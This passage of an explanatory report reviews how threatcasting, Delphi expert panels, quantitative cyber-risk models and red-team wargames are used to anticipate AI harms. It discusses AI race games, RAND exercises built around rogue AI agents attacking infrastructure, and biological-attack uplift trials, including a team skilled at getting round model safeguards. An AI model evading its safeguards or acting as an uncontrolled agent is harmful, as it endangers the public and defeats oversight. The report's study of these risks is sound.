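| Gate | Make AI research an open, collective effort | AI researchers and governments |
| Flag | Economic incentives drive AI development | Industry |
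| Flag | Private companies can match countries in space, cyber and other technology | Industry |
| Flag | The host country has money but few resources and little regional influence | International organisations |

Some items on the list conflict. One gate is to open up AI research, but one flag is the spread of powerful technology beyond governments, which open research could speed up. The group's milestones for 2018–2022 also include restricting what American researchers can do abroad. In the backcast, the group recorded several ideas for preventing the harm without deciding which to choose.

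### From 22 stories to three threats

After the workshop, four researchers spent 30 days analysing the stories separately. For each story, they examined the threat, the gates, the flags and what the adversary needed to succeed, and added points from their own expertise. They did not share their thoughts while they worked, to keep dominant personalities from influencing the others. They then met for a day, debated how to group their findings and chose the three "most interesting" threats, along with three or four broader themes. Research and writing took another 60 days.

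The month apart was a sensible precaution, but one dominant person could still have swayed the meeting. "Most interesting" is also a different standard from most likely or most damaging.

One of the three threats was surveillance and coercion. An adversary's AI could combine people's social media posts, medical records and camera footage to find targets for blackmail, as in Harriet's story.

Another was the "AI weapons factory", which group 1214's story illustrated. Inspectors can look for plutonium and centrifuges at a nuclear weapons plant, but a laboratory making AI weapons may look just like a video game studio. The comparison with a game studio is not in group 1214's workbook. In the published story, Gill's AI also manages the whole world's energy, instead of a city's electricity as in the original.

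The last threat was "careless destabilization", the damage AI could do to jobs, medicine and public trust if people noted the dangers but did nothing to correct them. Of the threats, it comes closest to a failure mode, although Johnson and colleagues also include adversaries who exploit the disruption. This category is so broad that almost any bad news about AI could count as a correct prediction.

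The recommendations repeat two of group 1214's milestones: a kill switch for AI and an international body to prevent its use as a weapon. Johnson and colleagues also recommend whistleblower programmes, which a company could set up within months, to protect staff from blackmail. Their advice to individuals includes "Trust your gut", which would be harder to turn into a specific measure.

Many senior military leaders did not find the workshop's stories compelling, so the team wrote *Engineering a Traitor* for them, a four-page graphic novella about an Army captain whom an adversary's AI gradually radicalises without his knowledge. The analysts chose the theme and invented a new character to suit their readers. If such a story persuades a general, it does so partly because of the analysts' writing, and the general learns little about how many participants thought the harm likely.

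### How much depends on the analysts

Jason Brown, an Army officer, wrote his dissertation after two years as Johnson's apprentice, and Johnson sat on his committee. Brown had expected two people applying the same process to the same stories to reach roughly the same findings, but he "struggled to reach the same conclusions" as Johnson. He came to see such differences as a strength, because analysts with different experience notice different things.

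That is reasonable if the aim is to collect ideas, but it also means a different team might have drawn three other threats from the 22 stories.

Johnson's process has three rounds. Analysts first summarise each story, then look for meaning by labelling and grouping recurring ideas, and finally look for novelty, which produces the few general findings that go into the report. Brown describes how this worked after a February 2020 workshop on cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction produced 44 stories.

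Brown noticed stories in which a small attack set off a chain of other harms. In one, a vaccine contaminates fisheries and causes a food shortage in Vietnam. He called this pattern "tipping the chain of attack", while Johnson chose "destabilization" as the central idea. Both terms appear in the report, but the title, *Digital Weapons of Mass Destabilization*, uses Johnson's. The name of one of the three threats in 2017 had also included "destabilization". The word may suit both sets of stories, or Johnson may tend to look for that idea.

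The same workshop shows how easily the news can shape the stories. It took place as COVID-19 was starting to spread worldwide, and 11 of the 15 first-round stories involved engineered viruses or other biological threats. Brown attributes this to the news, although some of the expert talks were also about biological weapons. Either way, the ten-year horizon and the die had not produced much variety, and the moderators had to ask for other kinds of weapons in the later rounds.

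Brown also gave four experienced analysts the same three stories about public health after a pandemic and asked them to think aloud. One spent a lot of time on anti-government conspiracy theories. Another compared the stories on a grid of trust against compliance, and a third judged an idea's importance partly by how many sticky notes it had. Johnson had trained all four, so analysts from other backgrounds might differ even more. Brown wanted to understand how they reasoned, and the trial was too small to show how often analysts agree.

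### What counts as novel

Brown distinguishes experiential novelty, an idea new to the analyst, from evolutionary novelty, a finding that permanently changes how people understand a threat. He considers evolutionary novelty the ultimate aim of a futurist.

One of his examples is the AI weapons factory, because nobody can reliably tell developing AI for games from developing it for autonomous weapons. Another, from a 2020 report on information warfare, is the conclusion that a country can be at war and at peace at the same time.

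Analysts can easily mistake something new to them for something new to everyone. One of the four told Brown that if 50 ideas seemed novel on a given day, other people would already have come across almost all of them. For example, many people who lived through the Cold War would probably not have been surprised that a country can be at war and at peace at once.

Looking for novelty can also lead analysts to discard dull but likely harms. Brown writes that "mundane and drab assessments are quickly relegated to the trash bin". Analysts also often drop an idea that appears in only one or two stories, unless it is especially striking. They might have dropped the imaginary bank's forged payslips for this reason, even though these were one of the harms that occurred.

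Brown assumes from the start that threatcasting works and gives insights that other methods cannot, so his dissertation is not independent evidence for either claim. He also acknowledges that he has no way to test whether one technique for analysing the stories brings an analyst closer to novelty than another.

### Checking whether the flags arrived

Vanatta and Johnson propose testing threatcasting after the event by checking whether the earliest flag appeared within the period the group expected and, if it did not, asking why. If defenders had acted on a gate, evaluators would also check whether the action had the intended effect. Vanatta and Johnson also suggest building software to search the internet for flags.

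The proposal would make threatcasting more accountable, but group 1214's flags are poorly suited to it. None of them has a date, although the milestones do. One flag, that companies have strong economic reasons to develop AI, was already true in 2017, so no one could watch for it to happen. The third flag describes the invented country's circumstances, so it is unclear what event an observer should look for.

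The detail about tanks would have made a better flag. The group could have written it as a forecast, such as "By the end of 2022, a country in the region will order at least 50 armoured vehicles without seats for a crew," and added a probability.

Even then, the test would cover only part of the scenario. If the vehicles arrived on time, the group would have predicted that correctly, but a stolen energy AI might have nothing to do with them. If they never arrived, export controls might have stopped them, so testers would need a record of which gates defenders had acted on and when.

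Writing better flags would also take more time than many groups give to backcasting. Brown found that participants concentrate on the story and neglect the solutions, and that newcomers often leave parts of the backcast unanswered. He recommends holding a separate session for backcasting, or at least asking another futurist to review a few of the stories.

In January 2021, Brown's team was writing up an October 2020 workshop on extremism in America when a crowd stormed the US Capitol. The team compared the attack with its three main findings, decided that it supported two and revised the wording of the third. This check was looser than the test Vanatta and Johnson had proposed, because the team was checking broad findings instead of dated flags and judging its own work while it could still change the text.

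## Delphi and the pooling of expert judgement

In threatcasting, a few analysts decide which stories matter, and Brown and Johnson drew different conclusions from the same ones. In a Delphi study, a larger panel makes the judgements, usually as ratings or numbers instead of stories.

Delphi is meant for risks with little past data. A bank can estimate its losses from stolen cards by counting past thefts, but it cannot do this for a harm that has hardly ever happened, such as an AI agent emptying accounts on its own. Someone still has to enter a likelihood in the risk register, and a single expert's estimate may be badly wrong.

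According to OTexts' *The Delphi method*, part of a forecasting textbook, the method's key assumption is that groups generally forecast more accurately than individuals. If experts make different mistakes, some cancel out when a facilitator combines their answers. Experts also read one another's reasons, so someone who knows an important fact can tell the rest. Anonymity limits the influence of dominant members and lets people change their minds without losing face. Supporters therefore expect Delphi to do better than a committee when there is little data.

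### The procedure

A facilitator begins by choosing the panel. This choice limits the later rounds, which can spread knowledge among the members but cannot add facts that none of them has.

In the first round, each expert answers the questions alone and gives reasons. The facilitator then summarises the answers, often with the median (the middle answer when they are ranked) and the interquartile range (the range containing the middle half). The experts read this summary and the reasons, and may revise their answers in the next round.

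*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version of Delphi with four questionnaires. The facilitator invites anyone whose answer falls outside the interquartile range to defend or reconsider it. This can bring out a reason the others have missed, but it puts a greater burden on dissenters than on people in the middle, whose reasons may be no better.

The rounds end when answers stop changing, when the panel reaches consensus, or after a number of rounds fixed in advance, according to *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method*. A facilitator who waits for consensus may simply wear down the dissenters. Extra rounds may achieve little. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that opinions converged at each round of RAND's experiments, but mostly between the first and the second.

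Finally, the facilitator combines the last set of answers. In *Delphi*, Dalkey recommends taking the median as the group's answer and not trying for unanimity. He considers it normal for opinions to still differ at the end. If a report gives only the median, readers cannot tell a panel that agreed on 10% from one whose members ranged from 1% to 60%.

### Counting bombs at RAND

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer first tried the Delphi method at RAND in the early 1950s, asking seven experts how many Hiroshima-sized atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* lists the panel as four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer.

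The experts' first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. After further questionnaires, they ranged from 167 to 360, so the highest answer was about twice the lowest instead of 100 times.

RAND kept its Delphi experiment secret for about ten years. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, describe the aim as obtaining the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts. The experts came close to a consensus on the number of bombs they were asked to estimate, but the experiment could not show that this consensus was reliable, because nobody knows the correct number.

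### How a panel can agree and still be wrong

Suppose the imaginary bank asks five experts to estimate the yearly chance that a fraudster with a cloned voice gets past its telephone check and empties an account. The true chance is 30%.

| Expert | Round 1 | Main reason | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | Police records show almost no such cases | 7% |
| B | 5% | Other banks have reported very few | 8% |
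| C | 10% | Reported cases are rare but rising | 10% |
| D | 20% | The software is getting cheaper | 12% |
| E | 40% | Banks keep most cases quiet | 15% |
| **Median** | **10%** | | **10%** |

The gap between the highest and lowest answers shrinks from 38 percentage points to 8. The panel looks far more confident after the second round, but its median is still a third of the true figure. The average falls from 15.4% to 10.4%, so by that measure the discussion has made the panel less accurate.

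Experts A, B and C all relied on reported cases, so they made the same mistake and their errors could not cancel out. Expert E knew why the reports were misleading, but a fraud investigator had told her in confidence, so she could give no evidence. When she saw that the others disagreed with her, she moved her answer towards theirs. Such conformity is one of Delphi's known biases.

The median made the problem worse. It keeps one member's wild guess from skewing the panel's result, but it also doesn't reflect how far an informed member's estimate is from the rest. Expert E could have said 90% in the first round, and the median would still have been 10%.

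If E had been free to describe a few of the hidden cases, the others might have raised their estimates to 25% or 30%, and the answers would have converged on the truth. The second-round numbers would look equally neat either way, so a reader needs the first-round answers and the reasons people gave for changing them to tell the two outcomes apart.

### Evidence from the laboratory

To test whether Delphi improves accuracy, researchers can ask questions whose answers they already know. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the experiments that had done this. The tally below counts studies.

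| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average of separate individual judgements | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Groups that talked freely | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The comparison with averages is more useful for anyone planning a study, because an average needs only one questionnaire, and the result suggests that Delphi's extra rounds usually help. The comparison with free discussion supports the claim that Delphi beats a committee, but it covers only eight studies. A tally of studies also doesn't show how much better Delphi was.

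Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured group methods. The benefit may therefore come simply from having some sensible structure, such as making people write down an answer before they hear anyone else's.

Laboratory panels also differ a good deal from real ones. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) describes ten experiments in which students at the University of California, Los Angeles, answered questions whose answers were in an almanac. This made it easy to recruit participants and mark their answers, but students mostly share the same general knowledge, so they have little to teach one another. In many experiments, participants also saw only a summary of the group's numbers, without the reasons behind them, which are supposed to make Delphi work.

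A real panel could do better because a banker, a hacker and a police officer each know things that the others do not. It could also do worse. In a group of students estimating the length of a river, someone may half-remember the answer and the group can converge on it, but no expert already knows how many AI-enabled frauds will happen in 2029. Checking national Delphi surveys decades later is a harder test than asking almanac questions.

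### Sackman's attack and the replies

RAND, which had invented Delphi, also published the best-known attack on it, *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974). Sackman compared ordinary Delphi studies with professional standards for questionnaires and experiments, including those of the American Psychological Association. He concluded that Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and advised companies and governments to stop using it until experiments had shown that it worked.

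Sackman objected that Delphi studies chose their "experts" unsystematically, and that in many cases laypeople gave answers indistinguishable from the experts'. Panels made snap judgements on complicated matters, and the questions were often too vague for the answers to have a clear meaning. He called the resulting agreement "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". Above all, few studies checked their answers against outside facts.

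He had reviewed about 150 of several hundred studies, and he acknowledged that he had suggested, but not proved, that most Delphi results were unreliable. He also did not compare Delphi with other methods, such as scenarios and gaming. A planner who took his advice would still have needed another way to estimate the same things.

Delphi's defenders replied that Sackman had blamed the method for badly run studies, since vague questions and poorly chosen respondents would spoil any survey. That is true, but if most people who use a method use it badly, its results are still unreliable in practice. Defenders also argued that he had applied the standards of experimental science to questions that no experiment can answer. This explains why someone might use Delphi, but it gives no reason to believe the estimates it produces.

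Rowe and Wright's later tally is a better answer to him because it supplies some of the experimental support he had asked for, at least for questions with known answers. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) notes that later methods also introduced performance weighting, in which a facilitator gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The bank could ask its five experts how many frauds of several kinds it suffered last year, then give more weight to those who came closest, who might include Expert E.

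### A panel of 272 on AI risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a three-round Delphi study that a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland ran between September and November 2025. The study involved 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals.

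For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or similarly grave damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. The experts divided the points twice, first assuming that companies and governments would add no new protections against AI risks, and then assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective measures.

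The panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe without new protections was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The five risks with the highest average severity were:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new protections | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
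| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

The team warns against combining these estimates into an overall chance of catastrophe, because it did not ask about the combined chance and the risks are probably linked. Treating 18 risks as independent, with a 10% chance each, would give about an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Some of the risks also overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could belong in either of the table's top two rows.

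The definition of catastrophe causes a more serious problem. A financial loss of $100 billion is far more likely than a million deaths, but both count as catastrophes. An expert who thought mainly about money could give a much higher figure than one who thought about deaths, even if they expected the same events. Sackman's complaint about vague questions applies here, although the team tested its scale on six experts first. The team also raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some risks already caused more damage than that each year.

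The panel's size is also less impressive than it sounds, because experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. Each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. People who specialise in a danger may worry about it more than others do, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry more about AI. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, the order changed, with overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranking eighth, compared with 20th for severity.

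For dangerous capabilities, the team gives a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval shows how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts, but it doesn't show whether such experts are right. The team acknowledges that its panellists are risk specialists without a record of accurate forecasting, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. It reports that the panel's figures agree with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but 2% and 20% would agree by that standard. Nobody can check the estimates against what happened until the five years end in September 2030.

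The panel is more informative about where experts agree. When experts rated who is vulnerable and who is responsible, the team counted a consensus only if more than 60% gave the median rating and at least 90% were within one point of it on a five-point scale. Ratings met this standard in 81% of cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% of cases where it was "moderately vulnerable". Experts mostly saw users and the public as the most exposed, and general-purpose AI developers and governments as the most responsible. They remained sharply divided on the chance of catastrophe, so the averages in the table do not represent a consensus.

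### Turning judgements into a model of cyberattack

A broad question such as "How likely is a catastrophic cyberattack?" forces an expert to make many guesses at once. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, break it into smaller ones. Their project, led by the AI risk organisation SaferAI, models nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by leading states. For each, it estimates the yearly damage as follows:

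Yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 gangs each attack 10 small companies a year, 5% of attacks succeed and each success costs £300,000. The expected damage is £30 million a year. If one expert thinks AI will raise each of the four factors by 20%, their estimate roughly doubles, to £62 million. If another thinks AI will raise each by 50%, their estimate is £152 million. Modest disagreements about each factor can therefore produce a large disagreement about the total damage.

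Murray and colleagues took the figures for a world without AI mainly from past incidents, security companies and police reports. Even these figures are unreliable, because criminals rarely publish their failures and victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations.

To estimate the effect of AI, the team used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for AI systems. Cybench contains 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws. The team asked experts how each factor would change if criminals had an AI system able to solve a task of a given difficulty. This step depends on the experts' judgement because no records show how many more gangs will attack companies once an AI can solve a particular puzzle. The estimates rely even more on judgement for attacks that begin by tricking a person, since neither benchmark tests that skill.

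The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They answered questions about only one of the nine attacks, in which a criminal group holds a small company's data to ransom. Even that required up to 50 sets of estimates from each expert, because the model had ten factors and five levels of AI ability. The experts gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. They discussed their answers in an online workshop before a second and final round. This was a modified Delphi, and the live discussion reduced some of the protection of anonymity.

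The answers show how hard the task was. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the starting figure for a world without AI. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. The experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers, and this disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable.

For the other eight attacks, the team prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to give estimates as five different cybersecurity experts. One human expert reviewed the results for implausible values. On the ransomware attack, where the team could compare the two, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and in some cases the human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage was more than ten times the model's. Five roles played by one model are also a poor substitute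 for five people, since all five draw on the same knowledge. The simulated experts disagreed less than the real ones did. *Scalable Delphi* cites an earlier experiment in which language models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's.

In the models, the best AI of October 2025 increased the expected damage from seven of the nine attacks, with the largest increase for amateur phishing, and decreased it for state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The language model's rationale was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But its ranges also tended to be narrower than the original ones, which lowered the averages, so part of the decrease comes from how the team produced the estimates.

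Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They publish the numbers so that experts can see where they disagree, which a rating of "high" or "medium" would hide. A security team that doubts the total can look up the assumed number of gangs or chance of a break-in, and replace it when better data arrive.

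## Red-team wargaming and what opponents reveal

The cybersecurity experts in Murray and colleagues' study had to guess what criminals would do with better AI. In a red-team wargame, someone plays the criminal and can change tactics when the defenders do.

The economist Thomas Schelling made the classic argument for such games in a 1987 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling* (2020) quotes at length. Schelling thought games had several advantages, such as holding people's attention and letting players try policies they would not yet seriously propose. But he saw no reason in principle why analysts could not reach the same insights by ordinary methods. The exception is that no analyst, however clever, can list "the things that would never occur to him", some of which an opponent can supply.

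The imaginary bank's plan to cap transfers, and let only a human employee lift the cap, did well when the team tested it against four scenarios. In a wargame, the colleague playing the fraudster might phone that employee in a cloned version of her manager's voice. The bank had considered cloned voices only as a way to impersonate customers.

Threatcasting groups and Delphi panels also bring together people who think of different things, so this benefit is not unique to games. But an opponent in a game has a reason to look for the weak point in a plan, and can look again after the defenders repair it. Schelling's argument still doesn't show that the opponent will find the most important weakness, or that real criminals would use the one she finds.

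Schelling helped to run crisis games for the Pentagon between September 1961 and October 1963, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2017). The games ran from Friday to Sunday at Camp David, and Attorney General Robert Kennedy was the most senior official to take part. Players in games of that period could surprise the organisers. In an interview in the archive of the Boston broadcaster WGBH, one participant recalls expecting that it would be easy to create crises that reached the brink of nuclear war. The first game was meant to study events at the headquarters of America's nuclear bombers, but little happened there even after many games.

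### The parts of a game

Suppose the bank spends an afternoon playing out a fraud. The organisers write a scenario, which describes the world on the day the game begins, and assign roles. A red team plays the fraudsters, a blue team plays the bank's security staff and help line, and a control team, sometimes called a white cell, runs the game.

Each side has information hidden from the other. For example, the red team might have bribed someone in the call centre, while the blue team might have a silent alarm on transfers to new accounts. In each turn, each team writes down its moves without seeing the other's. The control team decides what happens and tells each side only what it would find out in reality.

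Deciding what happens is called adjudication. An adjudicator can use her judgement, follow written rules or roll dice. If she thinks the employee would fall for the cloned voice one time in three, she can roll a die and count a 1 or a 2 as success. If the bank plays three games, the trick has about a 30% chance of failing in all of them ((2/3)³), and the bank might wrongly conclude that its cap is safe. Over a hundred games, the success rate would settle near one in three, but that was the adjudicator's guess, so the bank learns more from seeing that someone tried the trick than from how often it worked.

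The game ends with a debrief, in which players reveal what they hid and explain their choices. The bank might learn that the red team chose this employee because her name and job title were on the bank's website, and it could remove them the same day.

### Exploring, training and experimenting

Organisers who want to explore a problem give players a lot of freedom, hoping to see unexpected moves. In a training game, players practise a job they may have to do, so new ideas matter less. An experiment requires running the same game many times with one condition changed, such as whether players have access to an AI system. Freedom makes experiments harder, because two games may differ in so many ways that nobody can tell what caused the different results.

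*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* reports that in RAND's first political games, in the 1950s, the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons in their version, while the social scientists showed restraint in theirs. It attributes the difference mainly to the greater realism of the social scientists' game, which engaged players' emotions. But the players also came from different professions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of realism. An organisation that had seen only one of the games could have drawn the wrong conclusion about how leaders behave in a nuclear crisis.

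### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise about a race to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. The designers intended the exercise mainly for teaching, but the facilitators also use it to explore possible futures because players can attempt almost anything.

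Two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, a team chooses up to two actions and divides its research effort among AI technologies, some of which lead to more advanced ones. Teams commit to their moves without seeing the others' and can keep their own moves secret afterwards. The facilitator decides the results, taking into account each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic strength. Near the end, a dice roll usually helps decide whether the most advanced AI is safe.

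Players often stole AI models or research secrets, and the victims often found out only near the end of the game. Deception was common in most games. For example, a company might sign a treaty to hold back its research until it was safe, then continue in secret. In "quite a few games", the side losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI. This made the facilitators much more worried about a war between states.

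Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who designed the game, supplied many of the harms themselves by writing a list of negative consequences of AI, called "concerns", for players to deal with. They also gave the teams goals that encouraged a race, and set the rules so that companies would get ahead of any government that did not act early. Their finding that governments usually fell behind is therefore partly a result of those rules.

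The players came up with the treaty-breaking and the losing side's attacks, so these are closer to what Schelling had in mind. The attacks are an especially useful finding because a list of AI misuses and failure modes could easily omit them. A rival's fear of an AI is enough to start such a war, even if the AI doesn't malfunction or help a criminal. But the rules did make some of this behaviour more likely, since players who have secret moves and a score for cyber strength will probably try spying.

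The evidence for how often these things happened is weak. The three facilitators helped to design the game, wrote the paper and regularly compared notes. They completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the account relies on memory. At least 39 games included people working in or training for AI development or governance. Players who already expect an AI race may act one out.

Players also had trouble with some roles. Most came from Europe and North America and were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones. Even Americans struggled to switch between playing a Democratic president and a Republican one. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, but this is poor evidence about the Chinese government.

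The game's designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, partly to convince players that progress might surprise them. They later found, "to our chagrin", that the faster pace had been more accurate. The game was less accurate about who would lead. Its teams represented large companies, but start-ups built many of the best systems.

### RAND's Day After exercises

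RAND's Day After AGI exercises have no opposing team. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, often means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Players act as senior American officials who must advise the president during a crisis that the designers wrote in advance. A session takes two hours and players don't need to prepare, so RAND can repeat it with different groups.

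*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency". In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second, a week later, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

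In all four runs, players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for further Chinese action, perhaps around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do both at once, so players looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also realised they did not know which robots and vehicles the government could shut down, or how.

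The exercise tested the response to a rogue AI and exposed gaps in that response. It is not evidence that a rogue AI will appear, because the designers supplied one. All four groups worried about attribution, which makes it less likely that one persuasive player caused the concern, but all four also read a script in which the attacker was unknown. Smith and colleagues made small changes between runs to sharpen the discussion, so the runs were not exact repeats. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts and 17 were current or former officials.

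Nobody played the rogue AI, and it did not communicate. Players said they needed to understand its motives and psychology. Any game about AI systems with their own aims has this problem, because a bank employee can imagine wanting to steal money much more easily than she can imagine what a rogue AI would want.

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a later report in the same series, describes ten runs with 119 participants. In the scenario, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The designers again chose the harm and tested how players responded to it. Players' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Their advice also depended on whether they thought it more useful to restrict AI models or to pursue the people who might misuse them.

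RAND Europe used the format in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials in each session playing cabinet members. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a crisis over FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals use for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model that has few safety restrictions and that anyone can download, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer can no longer end the crisis.

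Shamir and colleagues write that six issues dominated the discussions, though their summary lists seven.

| Issue | What players had to work out |
|---|---|
| Crisis threshold | When AI-enabled attacks stop being routine and become a national crisis |
| National champion | Whether to act against a company the state had backed, and so admit a failure |
| Unreliable evaluations | How to manage risks that only the developer was in a position to assess |
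| Downloadable models | How to prevent misuse of a model that is hard to monitor |
| Critical infrastructure | How to protect vulnerable systems, for instance by simulating attacks on them |
| Institutional change | How to use the crisis to pay for lasting preparations |
| Allies | Whether to share intelligence with a few trusted countries or more widely |

The players' actions are more informative than the criminals, the downloadable model and the government's conflict of interest, which the designers supplied. The players had no agreed threshold for a crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. A government could fix this by agreeing on thresholds in advance, whether or not anything like FlowGPT ever exists.

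### An experiment on planning biological attacks

RAND has also used red teams in an experiment. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested whether the language models of summer 2023 helped people plan such an attack. Twelve teams of three researchers played malicious groups in four fictional scenarios. Of the three teams on each scenario, one, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model. Teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per person, and no defenders responded to their plans.

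Four experts in biology and four in security judged the plans. Each scored either biological or operational feasibility from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They used a form of the Delphi method, first scoring alone and then meeting for two days. For each plan, the expert who gave the lowest score explained their score first, followed by the expert who gave the highest, and then all of them gave final scores.

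Mouton and colleagues combined the two kinds of score with a geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan that scores 9 on one and 1 on the other gets 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5. The lower score makes sense because an attack has to succeed on both counts to work.

| Access | Teams | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 |
| Internet and model A | 4 | 3.64 |
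| Internet and model B | 4 | 2.96 |

Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, so if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. No plan reached a satisfactory score.

The experiment had so few teams that it could have missed a useful amount of help. Judging from the published figures, the gap would have needed to be about one point to be statistically significant. Model A also refused many questions, so the teams using it often went back to the internet.

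Differences between teams seemed to matter more than access to a model. Mouton and colleagues added three teams, all with a model. Two of them knew little about biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last out of 15. The third team was skilled at getting round models' safety restrictions, and its plan came first, though Mouton and colleagues attributed this mostly to careful reading. Only four experts scored that plan, and they did so without the meeting that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

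Mouton and colleagues limited their conclusion to existing models and advised monitoring new ones. RAND's press release was less careful and, according to Walsh (2024), said without qualification that language models did not increase the risk of terrorists or other non-state groups using biological weapons.

The result is now mainly of historical interest. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes similar trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan. Those who used the company's Claude 4 models scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had fewer critical failures. Anthropic calls this an important update to the earlier result. The models had improved, but Anthropic had also removed their safeguards, so better models may not explain the whole difference between the two results. The trials were also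 small, with groups of eight to ten, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which found no such trial at six other AI companies.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, concluded that models from 2024 could already guide motivated users. They based this on their own conversations with three models and had no comparison group.

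A good written plan does not guarantee success in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete a set of laboratory tasks. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, although the group with language models tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Language models helped much more on computer-based biology tasks. Zhang (2026) reports in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those without.

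The laboratory result may already be out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the trial's records in November 2026 for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had made serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning capabilities the person could not find elsewhere.

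AI companies still rely on red teams for such judgements. Anthropic concluded that a later model, Mythos 5.1, could not replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need for a novel weapon. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, that conclusion depends mostly on the model's failures in red-teaming with experts and non-experts. Anyone who relies on such a result should record which model was tested and repeat the test when a more capable model appears.

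### Language models as players

Human red teams are expensive and hard to assemble, whereas a language model can play an opponent whenever and as often as the organisers like. In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University had ChatGPT 4.0 play Russia against 15 military representatives from 12 NATO countries. In the scenario, which Wolfe (2026) describes in *Playing the Adversary*, a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort anchors in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard.

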